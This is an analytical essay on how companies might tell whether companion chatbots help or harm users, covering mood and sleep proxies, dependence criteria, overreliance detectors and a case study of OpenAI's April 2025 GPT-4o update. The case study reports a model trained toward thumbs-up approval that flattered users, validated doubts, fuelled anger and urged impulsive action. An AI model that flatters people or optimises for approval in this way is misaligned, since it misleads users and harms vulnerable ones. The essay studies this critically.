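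The model also holds $W$, the value of Ruth's time elsewhere, fixed, although it can change. If her friends drift away and her evenings without the chatbot get worse, $W$ might fall from 1 to 0.6. The net value of a session with the original chatbot would then rise from 5 to 9, even though the chatbot hasn't improved and Ruth's life has become worse. The company would be wrong to take her return as good news, even though coming back would be the right choice for her.

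### Mood

Companies can ask about mood in a pop-up after a chat or in a regular survey. The pop-up will mostly measure the relief people feel just after chatting. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) quotes a Character.AI user who wrote, "It makes me happy each time I talk to character chatbots." That could be true every time even if the user was having a bad year. It would be better to ask on, say, a Sunday morning, even if the person hasn't used the chatbot that day. Either way, the people who feel worst may not answer.

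Mood can also improve because the chatbot removes a useful discomfort. If Ruth feels lonely on a Thursday evening, she might ring a friend. If the chatbot relieves the loneliness every Thursday, her mood scores go up, but she never rings the friend.

It also isn't clear that the improvement lasts. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomized trials of sustained AI use, one by Kirk and colleagues and one by Luettgau and colleagues. Neither found a discernible long-term benefit to psychological or social wellbeing.

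### Sleep

A company can ask users how they sleep or, with their permission, collect data from a ring or watch. Few chatbot trials have measured sleep. Most are small, and they mainly test chatbots designed for sleep or another health problem. *The Development and Use of AI Chatbots for Health Behavior Change*, a 2026 review, found only two sleep studies and no consistent evidence of improvement. In one, sleep quality barely changed after four weeks and the proportion of short sleepers rose by 6%. The other reported a 3% improvement in sleep quality after one week.

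A more recent study, *Assessing the Feasibility, Usability, Acceptability, and Efficacy of an AI Chatbot* (Liu and Liu, 2026), reports a much larger effect. Poor sleepers texted a chatbot that gave advice based on cognitive behavioral therapy for insomnia, the standard talking treatment. After two weeks, they reported sleeping 6.7 hours a night, up from 5.3.

The study is weak evidence that the chatbot added 1.4 hours of sleep. It had no control group, and people who sign up when they are sleeping badly often sleep better a few weeks later anyway. Only 42 of the 107 people who enrolled were analyzed, and the researchers counted anyone who used the chatbot on fewer than four days as a dropout. The questionnaire also asks about the past month, half of which came before people used the chatbot. If people answered literally, an average gain of 1.4 hours over that month would require nearly three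 extra hours a night during the two weeks of texting. They probably didn't, but then it isn't clear what their answers measured.

Liu and Liu also mention a study in which people overestimated their sleep by 64 minutes compared with device measurements. That error would cancel out in a before-and-after comparison if it stayed constant, but not if two weeks of friendly coaching made people more optimistic about their sleep.

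Randomized trials give more reason for optimism. Liu and Liu describe one by Werner-Seidler and colleagues, in which people who texted with a virtual sleep therapist for six weeks had less severe insomnia than people who received weekly tips, and the difference was still there two months later. In another, by Philip and colleagues, people who got personalized advice from a virtual companion gained 48 minutes of sleep a night over 17 days compared with people who only kept a sleep diary.

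*App-based conversational agents for tinnitus distress and mental health* compared two chatbots with a waiting list among people with tinnitus. Scores on a 28-point insomnia scale fell by 2.6 points with Tinnibot and by 0.9 points with Woebot, though the Woebot change was not statistically significant. Scores rose slightly on the waiting list. Which chatbot people use evidently matters, but the difference between the groups only just reached statistical significance.

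Device data is scarcer. In *Exploring Personalized Health Support through Data-Driven, Theory-Guided LLMs* (2025), 16 people used a sleep chatbot that drew on data from their Oura rings, and their average sleep increased by 22 minutes. That gain is much smaller than the one Liu and Liu's participants reported, and perhaps more believable, but the sample is too small to be conclusive.

Even if these benefits are real, they may not carry over to Ruth, whose companion app asks about her day but doesn't provide cognitive behavioral therapy for insomnia. In *Assessing the Short-Term Efficacy of Digital Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Insomnia*, Chan, Cheng and colleagues (2024) describe digital versions of that therapy as effective in general, so the benefits may come more from the therapy than from the chatbot.

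For companion apps, most of the evidence consists of users' own accounts, and many of these describe late nights or lost sleep. One participant in *The Rise of AI Companions* stayed up until 2 a.m. roleplaying. Teenagers quoted in *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) described using Character.AI from waking up until late at night. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a user reported giving up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people. These accounts show that some users lose sleep to chatbots but not how often this happens, because people are more likely to write about a problem than about an ordinary night.

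The average effect of late-night use on sleep may be small. *Nighttime screen use, sleep quality, and smartphone addiction symptoms among medical students* found that longer screen use before bed was associated with worse sleep, but the correlation was only 0.076. That study covered screens in general, and a chatbot may be harder to put down than a film because it replies to every message, so the conversation has no natural end.

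A company can see from its logs that a user was messaging the chatbot at 3 a.m., but not whether the chatbot kept her up or she turned to it because she couldn't sleep.

Ruth's better sleep is ambiguous too. Talking to the chatbot at ten may calm her down, or she may be sleeping better because she no longer goes out with friends on weeknights, in which case the benefit signal and the harm indicator have the same cause. She may also be sleeping longer because she is depressed. More sleep would then be a bad sign, but a ring that recorded only hours would score it as an improvement, as it would if she had started taking sleeping pills.

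### When a proxy can replace the real outcome

In medical research, a surrogate endpoint is a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. For example, a trial might measure blood pressure because waiting for strokes would take years. The best-known warning about this practice is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST.

In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors with frequent irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, and that drugs such as encainide and flecainide suppressed those beats, so many prescribed the drugs in the hope of saving lives. The CAST investigators first checked that a drug suppressed a patient's irregular beats, then randomly assigned the patient to that drug or a placebo. Echt and colleagues reported in 1991 that encainide and flecainide had more than doubled the death rate, even though they suppressed the irregular beats.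 Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on either drug died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

Irregular heartbeats did predict death in patients who weren't taking the drugs. But the drugs also affected the heart in other ways, which couldn't be seen from the drop in irregular beats. Ratings could fail in the same way. Even if people who rate their chats highly tend to be better off in ordinary use, a change that makes the chatbot more flattering could raise ratings and leave people worse off. This is why the GPT-4o update of April 2025 is an important case.

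In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict test that requires a valid surrogate to capture the treatment's whole effect on the real outcome. Once we know how the surrogate changed, also knowing who got the treatment should not help us predict how they fared. Mood would fail this test as a surrogate for social life, because the deactivation experiment improved people's social lives without significantly changing their mood.

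Few surrogates pass such a strict test, but a company could use a looser one. It could run ten randomized comparisons of different changes to its chatbot, record users' satisfaction and sleep in the first weeks, and ask about their friendships, work and health six months later. If the changes that raised satisfaction most also did people the most good, satisfaction would be a reasonable guide to the next change of the same kind. The company would need to check this separately for isolated or distressed users. Ten trials of clearer answers also wouldn't justify relying on ratings to judge a more affectionate personality, which might affect people in a completely different way.

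Sleep needs less validation as a measure if the company draws narrower conclusions from it. The maker of a sleep chatbot can treat better sleep, properly measured, as its intended result. Ruth's company can also count her better sleep as a benefit, provided it doesn't treat the improvement as evidence about her friendships.

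## Which signs of dependence and isolation point to harm?

Ruth's company knows that she sees her friends less often and that she once typed that she could not face an evening without the chatbot. Seeing her friends less is the more direct evidence of harm, provided the chatbot contributed to it. Her remark is weaker evidence than it sounds, and her affection for the chatbot is hardly evidence at all. Users often express affection in chats but rarely mention lapsed friendships, so the signs that are easiest to detect are mostly the least informative.

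### How clinicians tell enthusiasm from addiction

Psychologists faced this problem with video games long before chatbots. Someone who thinks about a game all day, plays more and more and gets a thrill from it can look addicted by criteria borrowed from gambling or drug addiction. Charlton and Danforth (2007), in *Distinguishing addiction and high engagement in the context of online game playing*, surveyed 442 players online using such criteria and applied factor analysis, a statistical method that finds which questions people tend to answer alike.

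The criteria clustered into two groups. Charlton and Danforth's core criteria for addiction were conflict with other people or activities, withdrawal symptoms, relapse after trying to stop, and letting the game crowd out other behavior. The peripheral criteria were thinking about the game a lot, needing more of it (tolerance), and feeling euphoric, which are signs of high engagement that need not be unhealthy.

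Players who met the core criteria spent significantly more time playing each week than those who met only the peripheral ones, so hours are some evidence of harm. But *The relationship between mental well-being and dysregulated gaming* describes a large body of work in which high engagement did not imply negative consequences, even for people who played dozens of hours a week. *Core and Peripheral Criteria of Video Game Addiction* points out that a person can also be addicted without being highly engaged. For example, a night nurse who can't resist playing for half an hour when she should be checking on patients has a worse problem than a pensioner who plays all afternoon.

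*Gaming addiction, problematic gaming and engaged gaming* turns the distinction into a rule. Players count as addicted if they at least sometimes experience relapse, withdrawal, conflict and other problems, which are the core criteria. They count as engaged if they meet all three peripheral criteria and at most one core criterion. They count as problem gamers if they meet two or three core criteria and none of the peripheral ones. Taken literally, this rule would group a player who meets three core criteria but also plays to cheer himself up with people who never play. A company adapting the rule for chatbots should drop the requirement that problem users meet no peripheral criteria, because enthusiasm is not a reason to ignore signs of harm.

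Ruth looks forward to ten o'clock and chats for longer than she used to, but by these criteria both would be peripheral signs. Trying and failing to stop, or quarreling with her friends about the chats, would be more serious.

Official diagnoses require actual harm. The ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, includes gaming disorder, in which people lose control over gaming, give it increasing priority and continue despite negative consequences. The pattern must also significantly impair their family life, social life, education, work or another important area, normally over at least 12 months, so thinking about a game for that long would not be enough by itself.

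The DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, lists tolerance and withdrawal among the criteria for opioid use disorder, but it doesn't count either of them in people who take opioids solely under appropriate medical supervision. A patient on morphine after an operation may come to need a higher dose and feel ill without the drug. Her body has become dependent on it, which is a reason to reduce the dose carefully but isn't enough on its own to diagnose an addiction.

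Ruth's distress at the thought of an evening without the chatbot may be similar. People often miss things that help them, and if the chatbot is the main thing that calms her down at night, she would be upset to lose it. But a doctor chose the patient's dose and checks whether she still needs it, whereas nobody supervises Ruth's use. So Ruth's distress doesn't show that the chatbot is harming her, but it gives the company a reason to find out more.

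### Overreliance is common in chats, and visible harm is rarer

The most detailed attempt to apply this kind of distinction to chatbots is the Taxonomy of Relational Risks in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026), which was built from earlier research. It separates 14 behaviors related to emotional overreliance, which describe how someone relies on the chatbot, from 35 kinds of relational harm, which describe what happens as a result. The researchers looked for both in 114 conversation histories donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika.

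Three to five people labeled each history message by message. They counted a bad outcome as harm only if the conversation tied it to the chatbot, so a user's misery about her job would not qualify. They then compared labels and kept only those with majority support. Agreement before that comparison was decent, with a median of 0.76 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

At least one overreliance behavior appeared in 72 of the 114 histories (63.2%), and at least one harm appeared in 12 (10.5%). Even if all 12 were among the 72, a company that treated any overreliance behavior as proof of harm would be wrong in at least 60 of the 72 histories, as far as the transcripts show.

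The 63.2% figure is less alarming given the behaviors it includes. The two most common, sharing one's private life and treating the chatbot as a genuine companion, made up 62% of all instances. One user's request for a story about the chatbot's "life as a spy" was counted as treating it as a companion. Another of the 14 behaviors is saying that the chatbot relieves loneliness by filling a gap in human company, which a company could easily record as a sign of benefit. Nguyen and colleagues don't claim that any single behavior is harmful, and they recommend looking for patterns that recur and combine. Such patterns were concentrated in a few people, with five histories containing 61% of the messages that showed an overreliance behavior.

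The 10.5% is also hard to interpret. Much of the harm was fairly mild, and the most common type was "negative emotions". For example, one man told Replika that his wife was cheating on him, and he was understandably upset when it replied by asking his name. The chatbot failed him, but being upset by a bad reply isn't much like losing one's friends. Some of the harm also overlaps with overreliance by definition. The list of behaviors includes relying on the chatbot for emotional support, and the list of harms includes "dependency", which means relying on it for support, care or guidance to a degree that may be excessive. We would expect these to turn up together, so their co-occurrence is poor evidence that overreliance leads to harm.

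On the other hand, much serious harm would never appear in a transcript. The readers found one divorce and no confirmed case of isolation, social exclusion or depression linked to the chatbot. Some of the 110 people may still have become isolated. Among the 63 users with usable timestamps, half had histories that covered a few hours or less, far too short to show a friendship lapsing. People who donate their chats may also differ from people who don't. The researchers also excluded 41 histories that consisted only of roleplay, because a character's feelings aren't necessarily the user's. That was sensible, but it leaves out people whose problem is that they can't stop roleplaying.

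### The detectors missed isolation and compulsion

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether language models could find the 14 behaviors. They gave three open models (Gemma 4, Kimi 2.6 and GLM 4.7) a message with up to five messages on either side, and asked whether the central message showed a particular behavior. They scored the answers with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines sensitivity (the share of true cases a detector finds) with positive predictive value (the share of its flags that are correct). For 12 of the 14 behaviors, at least one setup met their standard, which included an F1 of at least 0.70 on the true cases.

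Detectors scored high on several signs, with 0.957 for claims that the chatbot is uniquely understanding or irreplaceable and 0.931 for handing emotional judgments over to it. These scores are probably inflated, because they are the best results from many combinations of model and prompt, picked using the same conversations that produced the scores. The test also contained one true case for every four other messages, while claims of the first kind appeared only 16 times in the 12,726 user messages in the full set of conversations. False alarms would therefore make up a much larger share of the flags in ordinary use.

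The two failures matter more for monitoring than the twelve successes because they are the closest of the 14 to isolation and compulsion. "No need talk others" applies when a user indicates that the chatbot has reduced their wish for human company. "Compulsive return behavior" applies when a user reports trying to cut down and being unable to. No setup found any cases of either, and the best overall score for both, 0.444, is what a program would get by answering "no" every time.

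This doesn't prove that language models can't recognize isolation or compulsion. There were only five instances of the first and one of the second, and even the human readers often disagreed about them. When the researchers showed a model worked examples, they took them from other users, so for compulsive return they had no true case to show. With so few instances, a perfect score would have told us little either. (One detector did get a perfect score, for feeling less alone, on seven instances from four histories.)

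More importantly, these signs rarely come up in chats. A user has little reason to tell a chatbot that she has stopped calling her friends, and she might not have noticed. Better detectors won't help if she never mentions it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that usage patterns over time and users' own reports may be better measures of compulsion and the displacement of human contact. Ruth's company could learn more from asking about her friends every few months than from rereading her chats.

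### When relief and attachment come together

Even a detailed conversation can be hard to classify. For example, one participant in the study, P11, talked to a chatbot called Lexa about a stepfather who violated family boundaries, a mother who gave her little support, and infidelity in her own relationship. She told Lexa that talking had brought her relief and made her feel much better, that she would always love it, and that it had helped her through some of the hardest times in her life.

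The researchers present her thanks for the relief as an example of dependency, but a company could just as reasonably count it as a benefit. From what the conversation shows, her attachment doesn't seem to have cut her off from people either. Lexa encouraged her to seek human support, and she took its advice to confide in others, which she said had helped her improve as a person. She said she had good friends but doubted that talking to them about her problems would help.

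But when Lexa suggested a therapist, P11 replied that she couldn't afford one and was beginning to hate herself. She also said that she had nothing left to live for. That statement falls under the veto rule whether or not Lexa had anything to do with her despair. We can learn much less from it about whether her attachment to Lexa was harmful. Her troubles at home would be enough to make many people despair, and Lexa may have been making things better, worse or neither. To find out, someone would need to know how she was doing before she started talking to Lexa and whether, without Lexa, she would have confided in someone else.

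OpenAI's definition of concerning reliance has the same problem. OpenAI looks for users who seem to be attached to ChatGPT alone, "at the expense of real-world relationships, their well-being, or obligations". This definition is better than one based on affection or hours of use because it requires the user to have lost something, but it is also harder to apply. "At the expense of" is a claim about cause, and it is much easier to tell from a transcript that P11 loves Lexa than to tell what P11 gave up as a result. This may be why OpenAI describes the 0.15% of weekly users in its estimate more cautiously, as showing "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment". That figure is far below Nguyen and colleagues' 63.2%, partly because most people don't open ChatGPT for companionship and partly because the taxonomy's criteria are much broader.

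OpenAI hasn't published a test of whether clinicians apply the definition more reliably. It reports that its experts agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, but they were judging whether the model's replies were desirable, not whether users relied on it too much, and the conversations covered mental health and suicide as well as emotional reliance. That agreement is only moderate. If the clinicians had approved of half the replies, two of them would have agreed 50% of the time by chance, so the reported rates would be only about 42% to 54% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Judging from a chat whether someone's friendships have suffered is probably harder than judging whether a reply was desirable.

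### Dependence scales don't settle it

A company could instead give users a questionnaire about dependence. Several exist, mostly adapted from scales for other addictions, but they may miss many people who consider themselves dependent. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. Of these, 74 agreed that they were dependent on AI, but their overall scores fell on the "disagree" side of every dependence scale in the survey. Their median answer to "I think I am emotionally dependent on AI chatbots" was the lowest possible, the same as the other participants'.

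The mismatch arises because only five of the 74 participants said they used chatbots for companionship. When participants described dependence, they talked mainly about using AI constantly, saving effort, and handing over their learning and decisions. One said that having AI do schoolwork had led to better grades but less learning, which are themselves conflicting signs of wellbeing. A scale that measures whether people could bear to lose the chatbot will not detect that someone is forgetting how to write code.

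The scales might also be right about some of these people. Someone can say she depends on her car without having a disorder, and a student who calls himself dependent on ChatGPT may mean something similar. Milton and colleagues' results don't show which of the 74 were harmed, so they don't justify replacing the scales with a single question about feeling dependent. They do suggest that a company should ask about skills and decisions as well as feelings.

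Session length, a popular warning sign, did not clearly distinguish self-described dependent users from others in the survey. The dependent group did open chatbots more often, several times a day compared with several times a week, and were more likely to say their use had increased a lot. Reminders to take a break in long sessions may therefore miss people who return in short bursts all day. Session length could be more informative on companion apps, where an evening's roleplay might last for hours.

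People's reasons for using AI may help predict later problems. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, asked 114 adults why they used AI and measured their problematic use a year later. People with stronger motives of any kind, including escape, company, entertainment and getting things done, scored higher on problematic use. Those who reported any escape motive scored about half a point higher on a five-point scale than those who reported none.

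The researchers found that using AI to manage feelings or overcome difficulties explained 77% of the link between social motives and problematic use, while frequency of use explained 22%. For escape motives, the figures were 52% and 17%. A company may therefore learn more from why people use a chatbot than from how often they use it, which fits Anthropic's survey finding about how people approach AI.

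The study is a limited guide to harm, though. Only seven people scored above the midpoint for problematic use, and nobody averaged as high as "somewhat agree", so it mostly compares people with no problem to people with a slight one. The researchers measured emotional use at the same time as the outcome, so they can't tell which came first. The outcome scale was also designed partly to capture people who turn to AI to relieve helplessness or anxiety, so some of the link with emotional use is built in. To avoid repeating another questionnaire in the survey, the researchers left out the items about being anxious without access and failing to cut down, which come closest to Charlton and Danforth's core criteria. The result is a good reason to pay attention when someone like Ruth starts using a chatbot for comfort, but it is weak evidence that she is in trouble.

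### Should a company wait for proof of impairment?

Researchers disagree about whether chatbot addiction exists. *People are not becoming “AIholic”* (2025) warns against treating intensive or habitual use as an addiction. It identifies at least four scales for ChatGPT addiction, all modeled on criteria for substance use disorders. It argues that new technologies have often set off moral panics of this kind, and that the label requires convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, psychological distress and functional impairment.

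Clinicians judge other behaviors in a similar way. *Craving as a transdiagnostic marker of addiction?* finds a consensus across diagnostic systems that the term "addiction" should apply only to use that causes significant distress and functional impairment. No official diagnosis covers addiction to social chatbots, according to *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (Vasiliu, 2026) also does not call it an established disorder, but notes preliminary signs that emotional attachment and instant reinforcement may contribute to compulsive use in vulnerable people.

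Some scales can give a high score to people who have no problem. *Development and Validation of Artificial Intelligence Addiction Scale for Researchers* sets its "high" band at the top quarter of scores, so a quarter of the original sample would have scored "high" even if none of them had a problem. The paper states that a high score is not a diagnosis, but a manager reading a dashboard may not know that. Social media scales have a similar weakness. *Addictive use of social media scales are not necessarily measuring problematic behavior* (2026) questions the practice of adding all the items into one total and using it to classify people as healthy or pathological. If peripheral criteria count toward the total along with core ones, an enthusiastic user can get the same score as someone who is suffering.

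Other researchers think the evidence already justifies concern. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, analyzed 334 Reddit entries in which people described being addicted to chatbots, and sorted them into escapist roleplay, pseudosocial companionship and "epistemic rabbit holes". Users reported several core symptoms of addiction, including failing to quit, becoming distressed without access and neglecting daily responsibilities, according to PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction*. People who post about addiction are a highly selected group, so these accounts can't be used to estimate how common it is. But they are decent evidence that some people lose control of their use in ways that harm them, whether or not a psychiatrist would call it addiction.

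*Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026) proposes treating intensive chatbot use within a behavioral addiction framework, because such use may destabilize vulnerable people and, in rare cases, contribute to psychotic symptoms. The article is a viewpoint based on emerging clinical observations, so it is more a reason to investigate than a finding. *Is generative AI use causing mental health problems?* (Montag and Becker, 2026) warns against attributing such problems to a single cause, since genes and circumstances interact in complicated ways.

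There is a practical case for acting early whether or not heavy chatbot use counts as "addiction". Charlton and Danforth's data suggested that players meet the peripheral criteria before the core ones. If chatbot users follow the same path, a company that waits for impairment will always act after the damage is done, and friendships are harder to revive the longer they have lapsed. Impairment is also the sign a company is least likely to see in a chat, so waiting for proof of it could mean never acting.

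This argument is convincing for mild responses but not for severe ones.

 

Charlton and Danforth inferred the sequence from how often players endorsed each criterion rather than by following them over time. Many enthusiastic players presumably never develop a problem, so enthusiasm alone would justify asking Ruth how her friends are, but not locking her out at ten o'clock. Nguyen and colleagues also want stronger evidence for more intrusive responses.

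### Ranking the indicators

The table orders the main indicators by how directly they show harm. This order is a judgment based on the diagnostic criteria and the evidence above, since none of these studies tested such an order against users' later outcomes.

| Rank | Indicator | What it shows | Where a company could find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Damage to relationships, work, study, health or daily duties because of the chatbot | This is harm itself, if the chatbot really is the cause | Surveys and follow-up questions; occasionally chats |
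| 2 | Repeated failure to cut down, or carrying on despite known damage | The user thinks the use is bad for them and can't stop | Surveys; logs of deleted and reopened accounts |
| 3 | Less contact with people, or less wish for it | Probably a loss, but it may have another cause | Surveys; rarely chats |
| 4 | Distress when the chatbot is unavailable or changes | Unpleasant in itself, but people also miss things that help them | Chats and complaints, especially after outages or updates |
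| 5 | Regularly handing over important personal decisions | A possible loss of judgment or skill, or just a taste for advice | Chats |
| 6 | Growing use for comfort | Emotional reliance, which may or may not become a problem | Chats and logs together |
| 7 | Affection, personal disclosure, and frequent or long use | Very little without other signs | Chats and logs |

The table leaves out statements about suicide because they call for a response whatever their cause. It ranks each sign on its own, so someone who shows the fourth, fifth and sixth signs together, month after month, may be worse off than someone who once failed to delete the app.

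Ruth's remark about the evening ranks fourth, and she made it only once. Her friendships rank third for now. They would rank first if she had been turning down invitations so that she could stay in and chat with the chatbot, and would not belong in the table if her friends had simply become busy with their children.

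## Why did OpenAI release a model its testers doubted?

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, even though some of its testers thought the new version seemed off. Users who tried it liked it, and OpenAI gave their approval more weight. Within days the company withdrew the update because it flattered people too much. OpenAI had mistakenly treated users' approval as evidence that the training had gone well, even though the training had partly aimed to win that approval.

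OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), sets out the company's reasoning for releasing the model. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives the internal story, based on The New York Times's interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

### From a new reward to a release

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals measure such things as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. For this update, OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which was sensible because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had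 looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes they together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Engineers made many versions of the update and A/B tested the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that one version, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. How often users returned had by then become an important measure for the team under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT.

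HH also did well on most of OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are run without real users. These covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly dealt with malicious users, so they were unlikely to catch a model that was too agreeable with ordinary ones.

Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said HH felt off in the hands-on testing that OpenAI calls a vibe check. The model did too much to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly.

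OpenAI had to decide whether what it called "the subjective flags of the expert testers" justified holding back an update with good test results. It chose to launch, a decision it later described as "the wrong call" in its post-mortem. HH reached all users on Friday, April 25, and users soon complained of unearned flattery. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. More worryingly, the update also validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the standing instructions that the model receives with every chat, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version.

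### Where the two accounts differ

According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers worried more about the model's tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior had created a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the company didn't count the Slack discussion as part of testing. If the employees are right, OpenAI had a more specific warning than a feeling that something was off.

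The accounts also describe the rollback differently. OpenAI wrote in its post-mortem that users got back a version with "more balanced responses". That version, GG, dated from late March, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained publicly that "the last couple of" updates made ChatGPT too sycophantic. GG may well have been more balanced than HH but still too flattering.

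OpenAI could have gone back further, but it didn't want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. This was the second time in days that the company had faced conflicting signals, and it again chose the measurable improvements. GG became the default again for hundreds of millions of people, some of whom had mental health crises while using ChatGPT that spring and summer.

### Why approval could not settle the question

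Suppose OpenAI had wanted to know whether the update gave better answers (call this $G$) or mostly flattered people ($F$). A piece of evidence $E$ changes the odds between the two according to how much more likely it is under one than under the other:

$$\frac{P(F\mid E)}{P(G\mid E)}=\frac{P(F)}{P(G)}\times\frac{P(E\mid F)}{P(E\mid G)}$$

Suppose the chance of a flattering update was 20% before any testing, or odds of 1 to 4. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Training that rewards thumbs-up clicks will probably produce a model that users like, either because it gives better answers or because it compliments them. If users would prefer the new version 90% of the time in either case, the last fraction is 90%/90%, or 1, so a successful A/B test leaves the chance of flattery at 20%.

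The testers' doubts were different because the model hadn't been trained to please them. If testers would sense something off in 60% of flattering updates but only 20% of good ones, their doubts triple the odds of flattery from 1 to 4 to 3 to 4, a chance of about 43%. So vague doubts from a few testers could reasonably have counted for more than a clear preference among thousands of users.

A/B tests are still useful. If HH had been slow, confusing or full of errors, the test would probably have revealed that. But it couldn't show whether people liked HH for good or bad reasons, and the earlier finding that people approve of many potentially disempowering chats suggests that bad reasons are common enough to matter.

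The way OpenAI chose HH made matters worse. After rewarding approval in training, OpenAI compared several candidates and picked the one users liked best. If some candidates flattered people more than others, this would tend to select the most flattering one.

Return visits could mislead in the same direction, since people may well come back to a model that praises them and keeps the conversation going. They do look more independent, because neither account lists them among the rewards used in training. Good offline scores couldn't rule out a problem that the tests didn't measure. Only the testers were in a good position to notice the flattery, though OpenAI seemed to have several favorable results against their one unfavorable impression.

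### Vague doubts and the cost of ignoring users

The decision was more defensible than it looks in hindsight. By OpenAI's account, only some testers had doubts, and their description of the model as "slightly off" gave engineers little to fix. GPT-4o had gone through five major updates in about a year, and it would help to know how often testers had similar doubts about earlier updates that turned out fine. If they complained about every update, their complaints about HH were weak evidence.

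Overruling users also has drawbacks. People who test chatbots for a living may prefer a drier style than the public does, and their taste isn't a measure of anyone's wellbeing. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and which outside experts judged safer. Some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. A company that dismissed every such complaint as a craving for flattery would make many people's chats worse for no good reason.

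But instead of launching or scrapping HH, OpenAI could have waited a week, asked the testers for examples of what bothered them, and checked how often HH agreed with bad ideas. This check was feasible because Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022 and OpenAI was already working on its own. Users would have gone a week without somewhat better answers, which seems a small sacrifice to avoid a mistake on this scale.

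OpenAI can reverse an update within days, which makes a risky release safer, but a quick rollback protects users much better from failures that annoy them than from failures they enjoy. It worked for HH because the flattery was ridiculous enough for people to mock it in public. Even then, the complaints came from the most vocal users, and average ratings may have stayed high all weekend. GG was apparently less blatant, and it stayed in use.

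OpenAI had already seen a hint of this in March, when Altman and other leaders received emails from people who said they were having incredible conversations with ChatGPT and that it understood them as no person ever had. On a feedback form, that would look like high praise. Altman asked colleagues to look into the emails, but the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

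### Can a wellbeing test stop a release?

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to consider blocking launches over problems with a model's personality, reliability or honesty. It committed to acting on proxies or qualitative signals "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, and admitted that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of that process.

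That changed on October 27, 2025, when OpenAI added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for future models. The emotional reliance test, described in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, checks whether replies break the company's policies on unhealthy dependence or attachment. The October version of GPT-5 complied in 97% of difficult conversations, up from 50% for the August version.

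In the same month, Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition. He wrote that the safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees with access to the message. He linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Wanting more daily users is reasonable in itself, since people might come for help with tasks like tax forms, but flattery could also help the company reach that target. Frequent return visits had already helped HH win its A/B test.

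OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant, a "more conversational" model, on November 12, 2025. The *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), a report on safety tests published with the model, shows that it broke policy in 5.5% of cases on the new emotional reliance test, compared with 1.4% for its predecessor. Early data from real users also suggested a decline, though with low statistical confidence. In releasing the model, OpenAI noted that it still did better than the August version of GPT-5 and said the company was investigating.

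The system cards for 2026 show a similar pattern. The table gives the share of replies that broke policy in deliberately hard conversations with simulated users, first for the previous model and then for the new one.

| Release in 2026 | Emotional reliance | Self-harm | OpenAI's comment beside the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (April) | 1.5% → 1.9% | 2.3% → 6.3% | None |
| GPT-5.5 Instant (May) | 0.5% → 3.7% | 7.6% → 8.7% | Largely comparable; the rise in emotional reliance was not statistically significant |
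| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 8.5% → 4.7% | 13.2% → 14.4% | None |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | 1.1% → 3.9% | 3.3% → 9.9% | Largely comparable, except for a statistically significant rise on self-harm |

The figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), and from the two GPT-5.6 cards. Some of the differences are probably noise. But if even a sevenfold rise in emotional reliance failures was not statistically significant, the test could easily miss a real deterioration.

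In May, as in August, OpenAI also pointed to live experiments that had found no increase in undesirable replies. This is better evidence than it had for HH, because it concerns the replies themselves rather than whether people liked them. But such measurements have wide error bars, as OpenAI acknowledged in the GPT-5.1 card.

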